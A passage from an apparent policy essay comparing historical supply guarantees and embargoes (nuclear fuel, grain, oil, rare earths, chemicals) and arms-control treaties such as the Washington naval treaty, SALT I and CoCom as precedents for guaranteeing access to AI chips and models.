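*Telegram 66020 From the Department of State* records that Fred Iklé, who headed the US arms control agency, told the West German ambassador that reprocessing made no economic sense for a country like Brazil, and that this should raise questions about its motives. The United States had more than fifty reactors and no working reprocessing plant. Economic sense is a useful but incomplete test of motive, since the German utilities also paid more than they had to for a supply they trusted.

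American pressure probably made Brazil's fear of a cut-off more reasonable. According to the Wilson Center, US officials pressed Europe's nuclear supply agency to stop sending Brazil certain nuclear materials, and pushed West Germany to leave centrifuges out of its deal with Brazil. Brazil instead got an unproven "jet nozzle" process, which performed poorly. It then mastered enrichment in its own secret programme. Brazil never built a bomb, and it joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1998, but it kept its enrichment plant.

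### The search for a neutral guarantee

A guarantee from many countries might reassure a buyer that wouldn't trust any one of them alone. In 1980 the IAEA created a Committee on Assurances of Supply, open to all its members. The committee stopped work in 1987 without agreeing on principles for nuclear trade.

Buyers of nuclear fuel wanted suppliers to honour existing contracts without adding conditions, while suppliers wanted to be able to stop deliveries to a country that might be building a bomb. Romania made the buyers' case at the UN in 1981, arguing that non-proliferation could not mean limiting access to atomic energy. If suppliers can withdraw a promise on suspicion, buyers still depend on the suppliers' judgement, but an unconditional promise would have obliged the United States to keep fuelling India whatever India did with its other reactors.

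The matter also became less urgent as reactor orders fell and the world had more enrichment capacity than it needed. The IAEA's expert group adds that national pride and weak economic incentives held back earlier attempts at multinational cooperation.

Interest in fuel guarantees revived after Iran's secret enrichment plant was discovered in 2002. President Vladimir Putin proposed international fuel centres in January 2006, and Russia set up the first at Angarsk in Siberia. *International Uranium Enrichment Centre in Angarsk and International Assurances of Supply* (Ruchkin, 2007) gives the centre's aims as spreading nuclear energy and reducing the risk that nuclear weapons would spread. Other countries can buy a share of the centre and receive its services but not its technology.

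Russia also keeps a reserve of 120 tonnes of low-enriched uranium at Angarsk. If a country loses its supply for political reasons, the IAEA can ask Russia to release some of it, and the country pays the market price. Russia has agreed in advance to issue the export licences, which addresses the German utilities' complaint about the United States. But the uranium is on Russian soil, so a buyer has to trust Russia to release it.

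The IAEA's fuel bank is closer to Eisenhower's idea. Gwin, of the American non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative, calls it the first fuel bank that no individual country controls. It holds 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium at a metallurgical plant in Oskemen, Kazakhstan. That is enough to run one 1,000-megawatt reactor, according to the energy research firm Enerdata. The investor Warren Buffett provided the first $50 million. The IAEA says donors pledged $150 million in all to set up the bank and run it until 2036.

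The bank is a last resort. Under the IAEA's rules, a country can buy from it only if exceptional circumstances have interrupted its supply and it cannot get fuel on the market or in any other way. The country must also have accepted inspections of all its nuclear material, and the agency must have no unresolved concerns about its compliance. A buyer pays the market price but does not have to give up enrichment.

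The bank began operating in December 2019. The Astana Times' *IAEA Low-Enriched Uranium Bank Stores 90 Tons of Nuclear Fuel* cites the plant's operator as saying that no one has since asked for its uranium. This may only be because no supplier has failed badly enough for anyone to need it. UNIDIR finds that most countries are content with the commercial market, so the bank has not yet been properly tested.

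The bank could still be of limited use to a country whose supply is cut off. It stores uranium as hexafluoride, which a factory has to turn into fuel made for a particular reactor. Kazakhstan is landlocked, and the IAEA has needed a transit agreement with Russia. The bank's conditions also exclude countries under suspicion, which may have the most reason to fear a cut-off. UNIDIR concludes that fuel banks have only limited potential to assure supply and cannot by themselves stop the spread of enrichment. It prefers jointly owned plants, but adds that suppliers that keep their own national plants will find it hard to persuade other countries to go without them.

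### Why the Emirates accepted

In its 2009 nuclear agreement with the United States, the United Arab Emirates committed not to enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel. Supporters call this the "gold standard" for such agreements. The Emirates ordered four South Korean reactors the same year and in 2012 signed fuel contracts with six companies, including suppliers from France and Russia. The reactors now provide about a quarter of the country's electricity.

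The United Arab Emirates acted as one would expect of a country that wanted supply assurance. But the guarantee came mostly from competition among suppliers, which hardly existed in 1974, and only secondarily from international promises. The country helped pay for the IAEA's fuel bank but hasn't needed it. It also had no enrichment plant to close, and it valued good relations with Washington for military reasons.

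However, the Emirates also obtained a promise that its terms would be no less favourable than those the United States gave any other Middle Eastern country without nuclear weapons, and it can ask to renegotiate if a neighbour gets a better deal. A country that cared only about its own fuel would have little use for that clause. The Emirates seems willing to go without enrichment partly because it expects others in the region to do the same.

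### Why Iran refused

Iran's distrust of foreign suppliers has a long history. Under the Shah, it planned 20,000 megawatts of nuclear power. In 1974 it wanted American fuel for eight reactors but got provisional contracts for two and conditional offers for the other six. It also lent France $1 billion for the Eurodif uranium enrichment plant and acquired an indirect stake that entitled it to a tenth of the output.

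The IAEA's expert group praised Eurodif because it supplied several countries while keeping enrichment in one. That was good for non-proliferation, but it left Iran as part-owner of a plant it could not control. After the 1979 revolution, Iran's new government cut back the nuclear programme, stopped its payments and demanded back the money Iran had lent France. When Iran later wanted enriched uranium, France refused to deliver it. The two governments settled in 1991, and France repaid about $1.6 billion with interest. France argued that Iran had broken the contract first, but Iranian officials still cite the affair as proof that foreign suppliers cannot be trusted.

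Iran had objected to foreign control even before the revolution. In 1975 American negotiators suggested that it share a reprocessing plant with other countries. According to Cleary, the US ambassador reported that Iranians resented the proposal as a way to impose international control. Kissinger supported such plants in public but privately called the idea a "fraud". The Shah had told an interviewer in 1974 that Iran would have a nuclear weapon "without any doubt", so pride and distrust may not have been his only reasons for objecting.

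Later events are hard to explain by distrust alone. Russia completed Iran's Bushehr power reactor, fuels it and takes back the used fuel. European governments and then a wider group of powers offered further fuel guarantees from 2005, and Russia proposed to enrich uranium jointly on its own territory, but Iran insisted on enriching at home. A 2015 deal allowed Iran to enrich up to 3.67 percent. Trump withdrew from it in 2018, which gave Iran another reason to doubt American promises. But in 2021 Iran began enriching to 60 percent, far above any level Bushehr could use.

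In March 2026 Iran's foreign minister said that 440.9 kilograms of this material lay under the rubble of bombed nuclear sites. If enriched a little further, it would be enough for about ten bombs by the IAEA's usual measure.

Before the United States and Israel went to war with Iran in early 2026, Washington made another offer. According to HKCNA's *美國能源部長：美願向伊朗供應商用濃縮鈾* (2026), the United States proposed free nuclear fuel if Iran stopped enriching for ten years, and Tehran refused. Free fuel did not address Iran's complaint, which had always been about the reliability of supply.

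The American terms then changed repeatedly. In May, Trump demanded that Iran surrender its highly enriched uranium or let international supervisors watch its destruction. By June, American negotiators would accept dilution under the IAEA, and Trump said he would allow some low-level enrichment. i24NEWS's *US and Iran zero in on four nuclear issues* (2026) described the ceasefire at that point as tenuous. Vesti.az's *В США заявили о возможности обеспечивать Иран ядерным топливом* (2026) reports that in September Energy Secretary Chris Wright again offered fuel in return for an end to enrichment and said the United States was also ready to fight.

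Iran had opposed sending its uranium abroad because it thought this would leave it more exposed to an American or Israeli attack. Supplying it with reactor fuel would not address that concern. On 25 September, *Iran offers uranium compromise as part of plan to break US deadlock* (Harisi, 2026) reported that Iran was now willing to dilute the material and transfer it to a third party. Two days later, *Mike Waltz* (Grenada Chronicle, 2026) reported that the American ambassador to the UN had said Washington had offered to sell Iran uranium for a civilian programme. The dispute over enrichment in Iran was still unresolved.

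### What accepting or refusing reveals

Iran's refusal of American fuel is weak evidence for Wright's claim in August that its programme had never been about commercial enrichment, though he may be right. A government can hardly rely on a supplier that has just bombed it. West German utilities, which wanted only electricity, turned down American fuel in much friendlier circumstances.

Acceptance can also mislead observers about a state's motives. South Korea's president, Park Chung-hee, decided in December 1974 to develop nuclear weapons, and his government began negotiating for a French reprocessing plant. Cleary recounts that American officials threatened to end civilian nuclear help and withdraw American troops. South Korea gave up the plant because it needed American protection, so its decision is weak evidence of whether it still wanted a bomb.

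A country's actions after refusing are more informative than the refusal itself. The German utilities found another supplier and kept running their reactors. Iran already had another supplier but still enriched uranium to a level its power reactor could not use. It may have wanted the option of a bomb, a bargaining chip against sanctions, or both, but it was not merely protecting its supply of reactor fuel. Brazil's motives are harder to judge because it had both real grounds for distrust and ambitions that fuel could not satisfy.

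One might also expect a buyer that distrusts a supplier to ask for a better guarantee, such as several sellers or years of finished fuel stored on its own soil. If it got that guarantee and still insisted on enriching, distrust would be a much less convincing explanation. In *Multilateralization of the Nuclear Fuel Cycle*, an earlier book from the same UN institute, Yudin (2010) identifies distrust among states as the main obstacle to shared fuel arrangements. Distrust may also at least partly explain Beijing's refusal of the H200.

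## What do disputes over grain, oil and minerals show?

Disputes over food, oil and industrial materials show more clearly than disputes over reactor fuel how a buyer behaves after a supplier proves unreliable, and whether the dispute spreads. A country that turns down foreign reactor fuel is hard to interpret because it may want a bomb, a suspicion that doesn't arise when a country imports soybeans.

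| Dispute | What was promised | What was cut off | How the buyer responded | Relations afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American soybeans to Japan, 1973 | Private contracts only | All exports for five days, then about half of outstanding orders | A small stockpile and farm investment in Brazil | Soured for a time |
| Arab oil to the United States and others, 1973 | No guarantee | Direct sales, along with cuts in output | A shared system of emergency stocks | Embargo lifted after five months |
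| American grain to the Soviet Union, 1980 | 8 million tonnes a year | Everything above 8 million | Purchases from other countries | Hostile before and after |
| Chinese rare earths to Japan, 2010 | General trade rules | Shipments for about two months, though China denied it | New suppliers and lower consumption | Better at times, poor again by 2026 |
| Japanese chemicals to South Korea, 2019 | General trade rules | Mainly hydrogen fluoride | New suppliers and domestic production | Hostile until 2023 |

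### Soybeans for Japan

In the winter of 1972–73, El Niño ruined Peru's anchovy catch. Livestock farmers who had relied on fishmeal turned to soybeans, and the price soared while President Nixon was trying to control inflation. On 27 June 1973 his administration stopped all exports of soybeans and cottonseed. *U.S. Embargoes on Agricultural Exports* (Lipovsky, Grant and colleagues, 1983) records that on 2 July the administration began to license exporters to ship half of the soybeans and 40 percent of the soybean meal they still owed under existing contracts. The administration lifted the controls on 1 October, once it was sure of a good harvest.

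Japan imported 97 percent of its soybeans, about nine-tenths of them from the United States, and Washington had not consulted it. Japan then began to invest in farming in the Cerrado, a Brazilian savannah whose poor soil most people considered useless for crops (Colussi, Coppess and colleagues, *Trade Conflicts and Long-Term Consequences*, 2025). Brazil's soybean area has grown from 19 million acres in 1977 to 117 million. Brazil overtook the United States as a soybean exporter in 2013 and by 2024 was exporting more than twice as much.

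Japan paid for only a small part of this. According to *A Transformação do Cerrado em uma Grande Região Produtora de Alimentos*, from Japan's development agency, JICA, the main programme lent $684 million and developed 345,000 hectares, which is less than 1 percent of the area Brazil now plants with soybeans. JICA calls the programme a pilot project. Brazilian researchers, and farmers who moved in from the south, did much of the rest.

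For years Japan also bought more from the United States, the supplier that had let it down. Its soybean purchases from Brazil fell from 185,000 tonnes in 1973 to none in 1982, while the American share of its soybean imports rose from 88 to 97 percent. In *International Policy Conflict*, based partly on interviews in Japan in 1986, Sorenson found that Japanese trading companies had lost money on their overseas farms and given them up. The government's new soybean stockpile would have lasted less than eight days.

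Sorenson also thinks that the Butz–Abe agreement, which the United States and Japan reached after the embargo, may have discouraged Japan from seeking its own overseas supplies. If so, reassurance did lead a buyer to take fewer precautions, although he gives more weight to the companies' losses. The embargo also gave Japanese farmers a lasting argument for protection. When asked about buying more American beef, one person told him that "some year you may decide we can't have any".

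Both accounts can be right, because Sorenson was writing thirteen years after the embargo and Colussi and colleagues more than fifty years after it. The new supply took decades to matter, and it may have helped China more than Japan. When China put a 25 percent tariff on American soybeans in 2018, Brazil could supply most of what China needed.

### Grain for the Soviet Union

The American grain guarantee to the Soviet Union began as a way to protect the United States, the seller. In 1972, after a poor harvest, Soviet buyers bought over 13 million tonnes of American wheat and corn without warning, which drove up food prices in the United States. When they bought nearly 10 million tonnes in one week in July 1975, the American government halted further sales until the two countries could agree on terms.

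Under the agreement they signed that October, the Soviet Union had to buy at least 6 million tonnes of grain a year from October 1976. It could buy another 2 million without asking, unless American supplies fell below 225 million tonnes. In return, the United States "shall not exercise any discretionary authority" to control exports of that grain, according to the text held by the Ford Presidential Library.

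The promise was severely tested four years later. The Soviet harvest of 1979 was bad, and Washington had approved purchases of up to 25 million tonnes. Within days of the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan that December, President Jimmy Carter stopped all sales above the guaranteed 8 million. GAO's *Long-Term Bilateral Grain Agreements With the Soviet Union and China* (1989) shows that the Soviet Union still received 7.6 million tonnes that year. This is good evidence that a supply guarantee can hold between enemies in a crisis, but the guarantee covered less than a third of what the Soviet Union wanted.

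The Soviet Union turned to other sellers. Lipovsky and colleagues give its grain imports by source, in millions of tonnes:

| | 1979 | 1980 | 1981 | 1982 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 18.4 | 7.3 | 9.5 | 12.5 |
| Argentina | 1.5 | 5.4 | 10.5 | 6.1 |
| Canada | 2.9 | 6.7 | 8.6 | 9.6 |
| Australia | 1.6 | 4.3 | 2.0 | 2.1 |
| Others | 2.3 | 4.2 | 7.6 | 5.2 |
| Total | 26.7 | 27.9 | 38.2 | 35.5 |

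Total Soviet grain imports rose slightly in the year of the embargo, although they were probably lower than Soviet planners had intended. The Soviet Union then signed long-term contracts with its new suppliers, including Canada for 25 million tonnes over five years and Argentina for at least 4 million tonnes of corn and similar grains a year. President Ronald Reagan lifted the embargo in April 1981, but the American share of the market was 35 percent in 1982, down from 69 percent in 1979.

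American exporters told Lipovsky and colleagues that the embargo had damaged their country's reputation and encouraged competitors to grow more. USDA Economic Research Service's *Embargoes, Surplus Disposal, and U.S. Agriculture* (1986) disputes how much this mattered, finding that the embargo rerouted grain but barely changed how much the United States or the world traded. American grain went to customers whose usual suppliers were now selling to Moscow. Sorenson suspects that Japan was one of these customers.

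The United States had to make a stronger promise to win back the Soviet Union as a customer. The 1983 agreement raised the minimum Soviet purchase to 9 million tonnes a year and let Moscow buy another 3 million without consultation (Reagan Library, 1983). Soviet negotiators also insisted on dropping the clause about American shortages. Congress had meanwhile passed laws that made another embargo harder. If a president singled out one country for foreign policy reasons, the government would usually have to compensate farmers, and it could no longer block contracts due for delivery within 270 days. The protection for contracts did not apply in a war or national emergency, when a rival would most need it.

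The promise was also easier to make in 1983 than in 1975, because the world now had too much grain. This put the buyer in the stronger position. In one year of the new agreement, the Soviet Union bought less than 0.2 million tonnes of American wheat, against a minimum of 4 million, because other countries' wheat was cheaper. GAO calls such agreements "voluntary and unenforceable".

None of this made the two governments less hostile. They signed the 1983 agreement a week before a Soviet fighter shot down a South Korean airliner, and both continued to build nuclear weapons. A reliable supply eased the dispute over grain but had little bearing on which country would have the better missiles.

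### The oil importers' pool

In October 1973 Arab oil producers cut their output and stopped selling to the United States and several other countries that they thought had supported Israel in that month's war. Importing countries responded in 1974 by founding the International Energy Agency (IEA). Each member must hold oil stocks equal to at least 90 days of its net imports, and it may count oil that private companies store. Members that are net exporters need not hold any.

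The founders also designed a system for sharing oil. If supplies fell by 7 percent, members would reduce consumption and divide what was left. The agency has never used this system. Sweden asked for it in 1979, after the Iranian revolution, but the other members did not agree. Members have preferred to release stocks together and leave distribution to the market, as they did in 1991, 2005, 2011 and twice in 2022.

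The sixth release, in March 2026, was by far the largest. Members agreed to release 400 million barrels after the war with Iran had nearly stopped traffic through the Strait of Hormuz. They had released 183 million in 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine, according to Bloomberg Government's *IEA to Release Record 400 Million Barrels From Oil Reserves* (2026). Asian and Pacific members could start at once, while those in Europe and the Americas started at the end of the month.

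Even this release would replace only 20 days of normal traffic through the strait, which carried about 20 million barrels a day in 2025. Fuel Oil News' *IEA Countries to Release Oil Amid Middle East Conflict* (2026) reports that the American share, 172 million barrels, would take about 120 days to deliver. That is 1.4 million barrels a day, or 7 percent of the usual flow. IENE's *IEA Tackles Iran War Oil Price Spikes with Record Stocks Release Plan* (2026) described the markets as "not convinced".

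A buyers' pool still has an important advantage over a seller's promise, because buyers can draw on it without the seller's consent. The Soviet Union needed Carter to keep his word to get its 8 million tonnes of grain, but IEA members could use the oil in their own tanks whatever Iran did. Members do have to trust one another to share it, as Sweden discovered.

A pool works best against a seller that singles out one member. Suppose ten countries each import a million barrels a day and hold 90 million in reserve. If one of them lost all its imports, its own stock would last 90 days, but the ten stocks together could supply it for 900. If all ten lost their imports at once, they would run out after 90 days with or without a pool. The Hormuz crisis was closer to the second case because it reduced supply to the whole market.

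Pooling can also look hostile. France stayed out of the IEA until 1992, partly because it worried that Arab governments would see the agency as a coalition against them. But producers lose only some of their power to threaten when importers stockpile oil, and they never repeated an embargo on the scale of 1973.

### Rare earths for Japan

In September 2010 Japan detained the captain of a Chinese trawler that had collided with Japanese patrol boats near islands both countries claim. Industry officials soon reported that Chinese ports were holding back rare earths bound for Japan. Ifri (2019), a French think tank, describes an alleged two-month embargo, which China firmly denied. At the time, Ifri pointed out that the cause might instead be China's export quota, which the government had cut by 40 percent for all customers that year and exporters had nearly used up.

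Vekasi (2018), in *Politics, Markets, and Rare Commodities*, treats the episode as a test of how much power a state gains by controlling over 90 percent of a material's supply. Japan released the captain within days of the first reports of an embargo, but China gained little else from the episode and, in the longer term, lost much of its Japanese market.

Japan reacted as though the embargo was real. It imported 28,500 tonnes of rare earths in 2010 but, according to the Canon Institute for Global Studies, only 6,100 tonnes in the first half of 2012, an annual rate 57 percent lower. A state agency invested in mines abroad and, according to Quartz, rescued the Australian producer Lynas from collapse. The World Economic Forum's *How Japan solved its rare earth minerals dependency issue* (2023) reports that by 2023 China's share of Japan's supply had fallen from 90 to 60 percent and Japan had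 halved its use of rare earths.

These figures imply that Japan's purchases from China fell by two-thirds. If Japan originally used 100 units, 90 of them Chinese, it later used 50, 30 of them Chinese. Most of the reduction came from using less. Japan was slower to change suppliers, and after thirteen years China still provided more than half of its supply.

The World Economic Forum was premature in suggesting that these efforts had protected Japan from another embargo. In 2026 relations are at a low again, and Wong and Jennings report in *China and Japan aren't talking. Will their rare earth trade go quiet?* that Beijing has already introduced limited controls on critical minerals, leading to fears of a broader ban. Japan can now survive a cut-off more easily than in 2010, but the causes of the quarrel remain, and China is still willing to use minerals in it.

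### Chemicals for South Korea

In July 2019, during a dispute over compensation for Koreans whom Japan had forced to work during the Second World War, Japan tightened export controls on three materials that South Korean companies use to make chips and screens. Exporters now needed a separate licence for each shipment. The Daily Star's *The high-tech trade dispute rooted in Japan's wartime history* reports that earlier that year Japan supplied 94 percent of South Korea's imports of fluorinated polyimide, 92 percent of its photoresist imports and 44 percent of its imports of hydrogen fluoride, which chipmakers use for etching.

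*The Impact of Export Controls on International Trade* (Makioka and Zhang, 2024) found that Japanese exports of hydrogen fluoride fell by about 90 percent, with no such fall in the other two materials, even though hydrogen fluoride was not where South Korea depended on Japan most. South Korean companies bought more from the United States and Taiwan, ETNews reported a sharp rise in imports from China, and the Korean company Soulbrain was building a plant to match the purity of Japanese supplies.

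Photoresist was much harder to replace. Tokyo Ohka Kogyo, a leading producer, told the Taipei Times (2019) that a new resist takes up to two years to develop. South Korean imports from Belgium more than quadrupled, but these reportedly came from a joint venture partly owned by Japan's JSR, so the supplier was not fully independent of Japan. Japan also kept selling photoresist to South Korea. In December it began to allow licences covering three years of shipments, according to Shilov (2019), in *Japan Partly Removes Restrictions on Photoresists Exports to South Korea*.

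South Korea therefore became more independent only where it already had alternatives. This fits Clayton and colleagues' finding that a supplier's power over buyers rises steeply as it approaches a monopoly. The case also suggests that a supplier with such power may hesitate to use it, since Japanese companies had a profitable business to protect and their government had made its point without stopping South Korea's chip factories.

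The trade dispute worsened relations for a time. South Koreans boycotted Japanese goods, and their government nearly ended an agreement to share military intelligence with Japan. Relations recovered in 2023, when a new South Korean president proposed a settlement of the compensation dispute, the political disagreement that had started the quarrel over supply, and Japan lifted the controls.

### What trade law adds

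The United States, China, Japan and South Korea all belong to the World Trade Organization (WTO), whose rules are a kind of supply guarantee. Article XI of its main agreement on goods forbids members to ban exports or limit them by quota, though members may tax exports. It makes an exception for temporary restrictions to relieve a critical shortage of food or other essentials, which might have covered the American soybean embargo. Article XX allows further exceptions for aims such as conserving natural resources.

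China accepted a stricter rule when it joined the WTO in 2001, promising to give up most export taxes. In March 2012 the United States challenged its taxes and quotas on rare earths, tungsten and molybdenum, and the EU and Japan brought similar complaints. China argued that it was conserving resources and protecting the environment. USTR's *Measures Related to the Exportation of Rare Earths, Tungsten and Molybdenum* records that a panel rejected both defences in March 2014 and that the WTO's Appellate Body upheld the panel's main findings in August. The quotas failed because, as InforMEA explains, China had not matched them with real restrictions on its own producers and consumers. The taxes failed because the usual exceptions to the general rules did not apply to China's promise.

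China announced four days later that it would comply, and it abolished the quotas at the start of 2015. The legal process had worked, but it took nearly two and a half years, and buyers received no compensation for their losses. It may also have left them more dependent on China. Chinese rare earths became easier to buy, prices stayed low, and Molycorp, which then owned the main American mine, went bankrupt in June 2015. A guarantee that makes foreign supplies look safe and cheap can put out of business the alternative supplier that a buyer would need if the guarantee failed.

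The law's greatest weakness is Article XXI, the national security exception. It lets a government take any action "which it considers necessary" to protect essential security interests in certain circumstances, including war or another "emergency in international relations". In a 2019 case between Ukraine and Russia, a panel ruled that it could examine whether such an emergency existed. The United States maintains that each government decides for itself. In 2022 it rejected several rulings against its steel and aluminium tariffs. It could appeal them without facing a final ruling, because its blocking of appointments had left the Appellate Body unable to hear cases since December 2019.

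South Korea took Japan's chemical controls to the WTO in 2019 but withdrew the complaint when Japan lifted them, so no panel ruled on whether they were a security measure. China complained about the American chip controls in December 2022, and the United States has extended them several times since. The WTO's security exception gives governments an incentive to call their restrictions security measures even when they have commercial motives. China defended its rare-earth quotas in 2012 as conservation and lost, and since 2023 it has justified its mineral controls as national security measures.

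### How AI inputs differ

The Soviet Union could replace American wheat because several countries sold much the same thing, but a company that loses access to chips made by TSMC has no equal alternative. Losing the most advanced chips is therefore closer to South Korea's trouble with photoresist than to the grain embargo. Even the less specialised parts of the chip industry have become more concentrated. According to the US International Trade Commission, about ten producers made 80 percent of the world's memory chips in 1995, but three had more than 90 percent of the market by 2014.

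A cutoff of soybeans or oil can also leave buyers time to open their reserves. Soybean exporters could still ship half of what they owed, and when an oil producer stops loading tankers, those already at sea keep arriving for weeks. Anthropic's foreign customers lost Fable the same evening the government gave its order, and they could not have stored it beforehand. WTO law would probably not have helped them either, because Article XI covers only goods, and access to a model on someone else's computers looks more like a service.

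Gallium and open-weight models are more like the older commodities because a country can store both. With enough money and time, it could also find other refiners of gallium, as Japan found other sources of rare earths.

The grain agreements are least useful as a precedent when a buyer's gain directly threatens the seller. American officials could sell the Soviet Union wheat for its people and corn for its cattle while competing with it in missiles, because the grain did not improve Soviet missiles. Advanced chips can improve both hospitals and weapons, so a government that guaranteed them to a rival would be helping that rival compete against it.

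## What do treaties that limited military advantage show?

The grain agreements did not address relative military strength, but rival powers negotiated over it directly in 1922 and again in 1972. From 1949 to 1994, the United States and its allies also pursued the opposite policy, withholding technology from the Soviet bloc to keep a lead. Like the two treaties, a cap on AI training would require a state that wants to be ahead to accept a fixed position relative to its rivals and let them verify its compliance.

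### Five, five and three

After the First World War, the United States and Japan kept building the large fleets they had planned during the war, and Britain had to try to keep up. President Warren Harding invited the naval powers to Washington. According to the U.S. Naval Institute, he told his secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, that if they refused to agree, "then we'll say 'God damn you, it's a race!'" In November 1921 Hughes offered to scrap 15 American capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers) that were under construction or newly launched (National WWII Museum, *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22*).

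Five powers signed a treaty the following February. Its text, in Foreign Relations of the United States' *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922), allowed the United States and Britain 525,000 tons of capital ships each, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. The American, British and Japanese limits were in the ratio 5:5:3, as were their separate limits on aircraft carriers. Navies had six months to disable most of their surplus ships and eighteen months to sink them, break them up or turn them into targets.

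According to the First World War encyclopedia 1914-1918-online, Britain gave up its claim to the largest fleet because it expected to come third if the race continued. It also kept the right to build any number of cruisers, which it needed to guard its empire's sea routes. The United States gained equality with Britain without paying for a race its voters did not want. France and Italy took part because Britain did not want to be the only European power under a limit.

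Japan was the hardest to satisfy. Its navy calculated that it needed 70 percent of American strength to win a war in the western Pacific. American naval planners broadly agreed, so they insisted on a limit of 60 percent. The difference was 52,500 tons, or one and a half battleships of the largest size the treaty allowed. But no ratio could have satisfied both navies, because a fleet big enough to make Japan safe was too big for the Americans to be sure of beating near Japan.

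Kato Tomosaburo, the navy minister who led Japan's delegation, accepted 60 percent in return for Article XIX, in which the United States, Britain and Japan promised not to build new bases or fortifications on most of their Pacific islands. Without a major base in Guam or the Philippines, the American fleet would have struggled to fight so far from home. The National Interest's *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later* argues that Hughes gave up little, because Congress would not have paid for the bases anyway, and that the bargain left Japan dominant in the western Pacific. Each navy was therefore strongest in its own waters, a kind of superiority that two rivals can both have only if an ocean separates them.

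American codebreakers read the Japanese delegation's messages during the talks, including messages about the ratios Tokyo would consider. The NSA, the American signals intelligence agency, rates the value of these messages as mixed.

The treaty did not provide for inspectors. Coe and Vaynman (2019) show in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that the great powers did not think they needed any. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, and the British Admiralty expected to hear of a new one "from one source or another" before long.

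### How Japan came to leave

The treaty limited cruisers to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns but did not limit their number, and the powers were soon racing to build them. In 1930 Britain, the United States and Japan agreed in London to cap cruisers, destroyers and submarines too.

The treaties lost their best defender in Tokyo when Kato died in 1923. According to a Japan Society review of a book by the historian Sadao Asada, the failure to get 70 percent had alienated much of the navy, and the Naval General Staff, which wanted a large fleet, gradually gained influence over the officials who wanted to honour the limits. *The Revolt against the Washington Treaty* (Asada, 1993) describes this struggle as ending in a "violent collision" over the London agreement. The Depression hit Japan hard, and military officers assassinated politicians they considered weak.

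Japan gave notice in December 1934 that it would end the treaty, which lapsed two years later. In *The Japanese Ambassador (Saito) to the Secretary of State*, Saito explained that his government wanted "the discontinuance of the ratio system" and the abolition or strict limitation of "aggressive war vessels". Japan had asked the other powers to join it in giving notice, but none agreed. In the American reply, *Statement of the Secretary of State, Mr. Cordell Hull* (1934), Hull expressed regret but accepted that any nation had the right not to renew a treaty.

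Japan clearly wanted equality partly because it resented third place. But equality would also have helped it militarily, because a Japanese fleet as large as the American one would have been much stronger in the western Pacific, where Japan was expanding.

The treaty limited Japan's warships but did nothing about its dependence on imported oil and metals. In 1934 American companies were still selling Japan oil without restriction, so a cut-off cannot explain why Japan left the treaty, though the fear of one may have helped the officers who wanted a bigger navy. In 1941, after the embargo, the same dependence gave Japan a reason to use that navy.

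### Enough missiles for both

In May 1972, Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev met in Moscow and signed two agreements negotiated in the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I). One froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles for five years. The other, the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, allowed each country two defensive sites with 100 interceptors at each. A 1974 protocol reduced this to one site.

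The freeze left the Soviet Union with about 1,600 land-based launchers and the United States with 1,054. The Americans could accept this because they had more bombers, which the agreement did not count, and were ahead in putting several warheads on one missile. Each country could also destroy the other even after a first strike, so a few hundred extra launchers would change little. Under deterrence, having enough missiles mattered more than having the most, and both countries could have enough at once.

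How many missiles a country needs for retaliation depends on the other side's defences. Suppose 300 warheads survive a first strike. If the other side has 100 perfect interceptors, 200 warheads still get through, but 1,000 interceptors would stop them all, so a country facing that many would want many more missiles. Limiting defences made it safer for the two governments to limit launchers.

The United States and the Soviet Union checked compliance with their 1972 arms agreements mainly by satellite, and each promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or hide what they were meant to monitor. A similar American proposal had failed in 1964, when satellite coverage was still too poor to replace inspections that neither side really wanted. Because satellites could detect silos and submarines but not the missiles inside them, the negotiators limited launchers. The method worked reasonably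 well. In 1983 American satellites detected a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, and in 1989 Moscow admitted that the radar violated the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty.

Competition moved to warheads, which neither side could count by satellite. By 1975 the United States had replaced the missiles in 550 silos with a type that carried three warheads instead of one, adding 1,100 warheads but no launchers. The Soviet Union followed with missiles that carried up to ten. The limit on missile defences lasted until 2002, when the United States withdrew from the treaty to build more of them.

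### CoCom's long embargo

The United States and its allies founded the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) in 1949. Most NATO countries belonged, and Japan joined in 1952. The members kept common lists of weapons, nuclear equipment and industrial goods that they would not sell to communist countries, and any member could veto an exception. CoCom was not based on a treaty, so each government enforced the lists under its own laws.

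Soviet computing did fall behind. In the late 1960s the Soviet government decided to copy IBM's System/360, a family of computers announced in 1964, and the first copies appeared only in the early 1970s. But central planning would have held the industry back even without the embargo, because it rewarded factories more for meeting output targets than for improving their products. The Soviet Union also lagged in cars and household goods, most of which CoCom never restricted. It matched the United States in long-range missiles, on which it spent heavily, and it stole much of the technology it could not buy. The embargo probably widened the gap in electronics, but nobody knows by how much.

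The allies quarrelled over CoCom's controls for decades. Britain abandoned the stricter list for China in 1957 because it wanted the trade. In 1982 President Ronald Reagan tried to stop European companies from supplying a Soviet gas pipeline with equipment based on American technology. He acted outside CoCom, and even Margaret Thatcher's government told British firms to honour their contracts. Reagan gave way within five months. In 1987 it emerged that a Toshiba subsidiary and a Norwegian state company had sold the Soviet Union machines for shaping quieter submarine propellers, and members of Congress smashed a Toshiba radio with sledgehammers outside the Capitol. The same year, a panel of the American national academies estimated that the controls cost the American economy about $9.3 billion a year.

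CoCom closed in March 1994, after the Soviet Union had dissolved. It lasted longer than either treaty because it required neither Soviet consent nor inspectors, but it also gave the Soviet Union no reason to limit anything in return. The embargo did require the cooperation of US allies. Today's chip controls depend on some of the same allies, since the Netherlands and Japan make machines that the United States cannot replace.

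### Why inspection can be dangerous

Coe and Vaynman note that two rivals that both arm often end up about where they began, only poorer, so they should prefer an agreement that saves the money. Fear of cheating is the usual explanation for why they don't reach one, though a state could remove that fear by letting inspectors go anywhere. Coe and Vaynman argue that states refuse such inspections because an inspector who can confirm that a base holds no banned weapons also learns how to attack it.

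In their model, one state can secretly arm while the other watches. Leaving out the discount they apply to later gains, the first state keeps its promise if

*(λ + τ(1 − λ)) × S ≥ λG − k*

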